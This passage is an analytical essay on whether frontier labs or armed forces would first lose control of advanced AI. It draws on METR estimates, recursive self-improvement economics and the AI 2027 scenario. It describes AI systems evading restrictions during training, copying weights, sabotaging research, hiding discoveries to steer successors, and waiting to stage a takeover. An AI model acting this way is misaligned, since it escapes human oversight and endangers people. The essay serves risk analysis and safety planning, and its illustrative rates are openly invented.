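A fast takeoff begins the same way, but the armed forces then fall behind. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 described a similar progression in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then takes over parts of projects under their direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. One professor expected companies at this last stage to try to remove people from the process "by all means".

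Suppose a lab reaches the last stage before it releases its best model. Thousands of copies of that model propose experiments, run them on the lab's own chips and judge the results. The next model arrives in weeks instead of months and is better at research, so the one after that comes even sooner. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Rodriguez points out that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next.

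People would not react any faster as AI sped up. When an agent in a training run at OpenAI got around a restriction on internet access in September, monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. In those 2.5 hours, an agent working 50 times as fast as a person would do 125 hours of work, about three working weeks.

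If one of these models tampered with its successor's training, the decisive failure could happen before any soldier had used a model from the series. The Pentagon would still be installing the lab's latest release. Officials could be present when it happened only if they already worked inside the lab or the lab called them in.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes fast AI progress month by month. In it, a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agents.

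| Model | Lab | Government | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Speeds up the lab's research by early 2026 | No special access | Contracts with the lab in late 2026, but slow procurement delays integration |
| Agent-2 | January 2027, internal only | Officials see it in February | The Pentagon attends the briefing and is most interested in hacking |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | The president's advisers see an early version by May | No general access; the public gets a smaller version in July |
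| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Officials join a committee overseeing the lab in October | None |
| Agent-5 | Late 2027 | Soon advises senior officials | Helps run an arms build-up in 2028 |

In AI 2027, researchers at the lab find evidence that Agent-4 has goals of its own, and an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee narrowly votes to continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. The military receives Agent-5 only after that, so people lose control at the lab first. The robots and weapons that follow help the AI kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, the lab builds a model that people can understand better, and a small group of Americans keeps control.

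At its peak in the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that speed, a 30-day lag would amount to a gap of more than four years, so the Pentagon's present target would be useless. AI 2027 depends heavily on this speed, which it assumes based on its own forecasts. If progress sped up much more slowly, the same actors would follow the slow path.

thezvi thinks METR's findings put real progress several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. A rough calculation supports this. In the scenario, AI has tripled the speed of algorithmic research by January 2027. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress and added computing power supplies the other half, the overall pace is ½ + ½ × 3, or twice the usual. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about twice the usual pace, but for October 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates real progress relative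 to the scenario, because METR studied only one company and attributed most, but not all, of the speed-up to AI.

### What the task-length trend can show

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human expert. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original version. METR combined three sets of tasks, from steps that take a person one second to research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours. It then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

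*METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's essay on METR's revision of the measure, reports that the length of tasks AI systems can do has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At the earlier rate, a military 12 months behind a lab would have had systems able to do tasks a third as long as the lab's systems could, but at the newer rate they would be only a tenth as long. The essay expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, after companies have moved a large share of their computing to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good results. It still gives a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence.

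The measure becomes unreliable for strong models because METR has few long tasks to give them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, a leading model in late 2025, based on very few samples at that length. The upper limit of METR's estimate was above 20 hours. The revision added longer tasks, but models have improved a great deal since.

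Opus 4.5's figure fell to 27 minutes when the required success rate was 80%. The shorter figure is the better guide for a headquarters that relies on one answer, but the longer one might be better for judging the risk of AI escape, because when a lab runs thousands of agents, a risky plan has many chances and needs to work only once.

### Does the research loop sustain itself?

Whether AI research turns into a fast takeoff depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even when a lab adds no people or chips. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, the loop sustains itself if

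a + b × c > 1.

*a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, which falls if good ideas get harder to find. *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capability, and *b* is the effect of that capability on further discovery. The total effect is *a* + *bc*. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the total is 0.8, and progress slows down unless the lab keeps adding resources. If AI became so useful in research that *b* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1, and progress would speed up even without added resources.

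Cunningham and colleagues calculate from limited data that, for AI progress to sustain itself by speeding up AI research, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this estimate AI progress does not sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and note that the gain per point has been rising.

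A loop that passes the threshold can also fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step became free, the total cost would only halve, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". During a spurt at three times the ordinary pace, a three-month lag would equal nine months of ordinary progress, but three months after the spurt ended, the gap would be back to three. A spurt would therefore widen a lab's lead only temporarily, which is dangerous mainly if models learn to escape during that time.

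The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding, mathematics and algorithm design, but make little progress on messier tasks. Hacking is easy to check because an attack either works or fails. A lab could then have an agent with the skills to escape long before it had a much better military planner.

In a slower loop through the economy, better models earn money that pays for more chips and data. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This loop pushes labs to sell their best models, so an acceleration that depended on it would give military customers better models too, whereas one that came from better software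 alone would not.

### The newest evidence, and who believes it

METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests a stronger loop than the September calculation did, and Cunningham worked on both. METR would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times with new data.

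The two results are compatible. A lab can double its pace while adding staff and chips, yet not reach the point where progress would keep accelerating if it stopped adding them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' models, and suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

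On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety document saying that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the company's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the next day the company told US financial regulators it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what current models had done.

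Forecasters draw very different conclusions from such evidence. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, infers from an eightfold rise in the code merged each day that researchers at Anthropic get more than twice as much done as before. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and some of his colleagues reject his conclusion.

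Field and colleagues found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs were. Lab staff see unreleased models, which may make them better informed. They also work among people who expect rapid progress, and many own shares whose value depends on it.

### Control that erodes everywhere

Both paths assume that control fails in a particular place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system escaping or hiding its goals. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. As AI takes over the work, companies need fewer employees and governments rely less on their citizens' taxes and cooperation, so both have less reason to respond to what people want.

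Governments have long needed soldiers who were willing to fight, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on their own people. A force that relied on AI for planning and machines for fighting would remove that check on the government. The change would happen gradually, through purchases that might each make the force safer or more effective. A country that held back would fear defeat by one that adopted the technology, and an army's growing dependence on AI suppliers could give those companies more political power.

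The argument has weaknesses. Slow change leaves time for voters and courts to respond, and people have regained power from large institutions before. AI systems might also keep obeying whoever commands them, in which case a few people would hold great power but humans would still control AI. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the people in charge would face the same competition and be replaced if they kept humans in roles that machines did better.

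If institutions lose control gradually, it may be impossible to say whether a lab or a military loses it first. Labs are further along in handing their own work to AI, but armed forces, banks and public agencies could all, within a few years of one another, pass the point where they can easily take the work back, and nobody could identify the exact day. It would help to know whether staff could still do the job without the system, and how often they overrule it. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for labs, in which the company plants flawed proposals from its agents and counts how many the human reviewers reject.

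## Does coming second make the military setting secondary?

Where a dangerous system first exists may differ from where people first lose control of it, and from where that loss does the most harm. The military setting therefore doesn't matter less just because the labs get each model first.

A dangerous capability can first exist in one place and do its harm in another. The NSA had EternalBlue first and then lost control of it, but some of the worst harm fell on English hospitals. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the dangerous system first exists at a lab, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control. American commanders speed up its military use only in 2028, after it convinces them that China is building terrifying new weapons. Chinese AI systems use the same argument in Beijing. The killing happens worldwide in 2030.

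A milder failure could happen first in military use. A lab might use a model for months without trouble and release it, and people might lose control of it only after a military command connects it to planning software. Most of the harm would then come from military use, even though a lab built the model.

The labs' lead determines only where a dangerous system first exists. Anyone deciding where to put safety researchers or money also needs answers to the other two questions.

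### How much a head start settles

The earlier calculation about takeoff speed used the same risk of losing control for the lab and the military. If we let the risks differ, we can see more clearly when the lab's lead also makes the first failure likely to happen there. Suppose that once a dangerous system exists, the lab loses control of it at a constant rate *a* per month, so *a* = 0.01 means a risk of about 1% a month. A military gets the system *L* months later and then loses control of it at a rate *b*.

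For the military to be first, the lab must get through its head start without losing control, which has a probability of e^(−aL). After that both are at risk, and the chance that the military fails first is its share of the combined risk, b ÷ (a + b). If somebody eventually loses control, the chance that the military is first is therefore

e^(−aL) × b ÷ (a + b).

The rates in the table are invented.

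| Lab's monthly rate | Military's monthly rate | Head start | Chance that the military is first | How many times worse a military loss must be for equal expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 12 months | 44% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 months | 15% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 month | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 12 months | 67% | 0.5 |

At the lowest rates, the lab's year-long head start hardly matters, because the lab has an 89% chance of getting through that year safely. If the military is three times as likely as the lab to lose control in a given month, the first failure is still more likely to happen in the military. At ten times those rates, a year's head start matters a great deal, but a one-month head start does not.

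A head start therefore makes the military setting secondary only if the lab is likely to lose control during it. If the lab and the military would lose control at equal rates once both have the system, the military's chance of losing control first falls below 10% only if the lab has more than an 80% chance of losing control before the military gets the system. Someone that pessimistic about the labs has good reason to concentrate on them, but anyone who expects the labs to manage their new models reasonably well should take the military seriously, because most of the remaining risk comes after the head start.

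The last column of the table accounts for harm. Even if the military has only a 15% chance of being first, the two settings carry equal expected harm if a military loss would be about six times as bad as a civilian one. A factor of six is small compared with the uncertainty about harm. In the playbook, Stix and colleagues estimated damage of between $30 billion and $550 trillion for their 12 concrete scenarios. This uncertainty could also make the civilian setting the more harmful one, since the worst loss might begin in a lab.

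The lab's rate is probably not zero, because METR found that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). If the attack on Hugging Face was the only time in 2026 that a lab temporarily lost control, the rate of temporary losses across the industry was about one a year, or 0.08 a month. But OpenAI regained control within two weeks, and a permanent loss is presumably much rarer. Secrecy prevents even this crude estimate for the military.

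### What the model leaves out

With constant rates, somebody is certain to lose control eventually, but in practice companies retire their models. If everyone stops using the system after two years, with rates of 0.01 and a 12-month head start, there is a 70% chance that nobody ever loses control of it. If somebody does, the military is first 31% of the time instead of 44%, because the head start takes up half of the system's life.

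The rates would also change over time. A lab's rate might fall as its staff find and fix faults, or rise as they hand more of their research to AI agents. A military's rate could jump when a war starts.

The two rates are also linked, because the lab and the military use the same model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, which would make either of them lose control of it at a rate of 0.1 a month, and that otherwise it is harmless. If the lab uses the model for a year without incident, the chance that it has the flaw falls to 23%, but after only one month without incident it is still 48%. A long lag therefore makes the military safer, because the lab's use serves as a test. With the Pentagon's 30-day target, the military would lose much of that protection.

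A year without incidents in the lab is reassuring only if a flaw would have appeared there. It is much less reassuring if the model can detect when people are testing it, or if the flaw appears only when the model has access to something no lab would give it, such as a list of targets.

### Arguments for putting the labs first

An AI system could escape without any military using it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists what a misaligned agent could do while only its developer is using it, such as sabotaging research, copying its own weights, or persuading or coercing people into supporting it. METR thinks some of these risks could arise even during training. It compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require precautions long before anyone uses the product. Even after a company stops using a model, someone could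 still steal its weights.

Pistillo and colleagues argue for this view most clearly. They recall that in 2025 their organisation, Apollo Research, expected systems in internal use to pose the highest risk of loss of control, and they think the incidents of 2026 bore this out. They also argue that the danger exists even if AI does not learn to build its own successors without people, because agents are already deeply involved in AI research and people check less and less of what they do. If a system escaped from a lab and nobody could stop it, careful rules for military AI would come too late.

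Fixing a model in the lab protects the Pentagon and also other later users, such as hospitals and banks, that a safeguard at the Pentagon would not cover. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a company's own use of its models as "upstream" of their release, because what the company does with its best systems today determines which systems its customers get, and when. The lab's staff also have the training records and expertise to find the cause of a fault, which most customers lack.

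The better ending of *AI 2027* depends on the lab that built Agent-4 shutting it down before any soldier has used it. The lab cuts off the shared memory through which the model's half a million copies communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and learn that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries so that it could make the next model serve its own goals.

The repair slows the lab's research, however. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and a Chinese rival starts to catch up. To protect the lab's lead, the president makes its American competitors sell it most of their computing power. A lab without that kind of help would be under more pressure to keep using the flawed model.

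These arguments are a good reason to fund work on the labs first, particularly for systems capable of escaping. How much risk remains in the military setting depends on whether the labs notice faults and are willing to act on them.

### A flaw can travel with the model

A lab cannot fix a flaw it has not found, and Pistillo and colleagues themselves describe how such a flaw could leave the lab. A misaligned agent that helps run safety tests could hide its successor's faults, and the company might then release that successor with too few safeguards. In that case a failure in the company's internal use of AI would cause the loss of control, but the loss could happen at a customer, including a military one.

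Better alignment would not remove every danger either. Stix and colleagues argue in the playbook that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, ordinary malfunctions would probably still happen occasionally, and nobody could rule them out in advance. Someone would have to contain them wherever the system was used.

Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion about law. He wants the law of armed conflict to govern how developers design high-stakes systems as well as how soldiers use them. But he thinks design rules are only half the solution, so he also wants stronger reviews before use and oversight that can work under secrecy. One reason is that people in war are poor at noticing their own mistakes. He cites military researchers who attributed about half of all incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring problem. Officers with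 the same bias would now be checking targets that an AI system suggests.

### Access that a lab would not give

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk, namely how important the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is permitted to do. All three can be greater in a military than in a lab, but they vary within each. Stix and colleagues contrast a model that transcribes old documents in a military archive with one inside a targeting system. They are concerned that a malfunction in the second would have worse consequences, partly because complex systems and short deadlines let one failure set off others before anyone can intervene. They do not claim that the second is more likely to malfunction. They would reject some uses whatever the benefits, such as giving an AI system direct control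 of nuclear weapons.

Labs also give their agents dangerous access, notably to the code and data that train the next model. Stix and colleagues treat AI research as a high-stakes setting too, partly because of concerns that using AI to speed it up could make capabilities grow explosively. The two settings therefore differ in the kind of harm they make more likely, since a lab's agent is better placed to corrupt later models and a military's agent is better placed to start or widen a war.

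People could also lose control in war without any system escaping or breaking a rule. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes armed forces bringing AI into decisions about whether and how to fight because an enemy might be doing the same. The paper adds that the companies selling such tools may have exaggerated the threat. Repairing the model does not give leaders back the decisions they have handed over in this way.

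### Whether war raises the risk

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, give the most detailed argument that fighting makes loss of control more likely. They suggest three ways that conflicts other than wars between great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could add to the danger.

- Pressure of time and scarce resources could lead governments or armed groups to build misaligned systems into command, logistics and intelligence.
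- Commanders might give those systems more information and authority, especially where a long war has worn down the institutions that would normally supervise them.
- Failures could be harder to detect and stop. Outsiders might not see what was happening, might be unable to tell that an AI system had caused it, or might have no safe way to reach the system and shut it down.

In the head-start model, the first two would raise the military's monthly rate, while the last would mostly increase the harm.

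Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that each mechanism has a plausible opposite. Commanders may prefer a predictable system when a mistake could lose a battle. Making a model safer may barely reduce its performance, which would remove the reason to skimp on safety. AI might help a weak government keep better records, and satellite images could expose more of what happens in a war zone. Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their study and decline to quantify it. That risk also depends on the warring parties getting highly capable AI, though open-weight releases make that more likely.

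Saying that the military's monthly rate is three times the lab's, as in the last row of the table, would therefore be a guess. But the Pentagon has said it is willing to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed, which is a reason not to assume that its rate is lower than the lab's.

### Armed forces as a system's next step

A system that escapes from a lab might still need to use the armed forces or prevent them from stopping it. In *AI 2027*, human control of the armed forces is one of the last things holding back the AI system Agent-5. It could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but it decides to wait because people could probably still shut it down and have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. It gains influence over politicians, then a role in the military, and by 2030 people have no means of resisting.

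Paul Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a failure from which people could not recover would probably come at a time of unusual vulnerability, such as a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack. On this view, a war could make a failure permanent regardless of where it began.

Limits on what AI systems can do inside an armed force would also protect people against a system that had already escaped from a lab, which is the best reply to the claim that military precautions would come too late. The limits would do nothing against a system that could build its own weapons without the military's help, so they are most valuable before any system can do that.

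### Every new model brings a new risk

A lab that gets safely through its head start with one model soon has a head start with another. How much these repeated head starts help the military depends on when faults appear. Suppose that a lab and a military both replace a dangerous model every six months, with the military always two months behind. If the risk stays constant while a model is in use, the lead matters only in the first two months, because after that both are always running a dangerous model. If faults mostly appear in the first weeks of use, the lab will tend to encounter each one before the military does.

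The incidents of 2026 fit better with faults that appear early than with faults that appear late, since OpenAI's agents were already evading restrictions during training. However, late failures on classified networks would be less likely to become public. Early faults would also be a problem for a military that updates quickly. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, officers' experience came from the earlier model and was poor evidence of how the replacements would behave.
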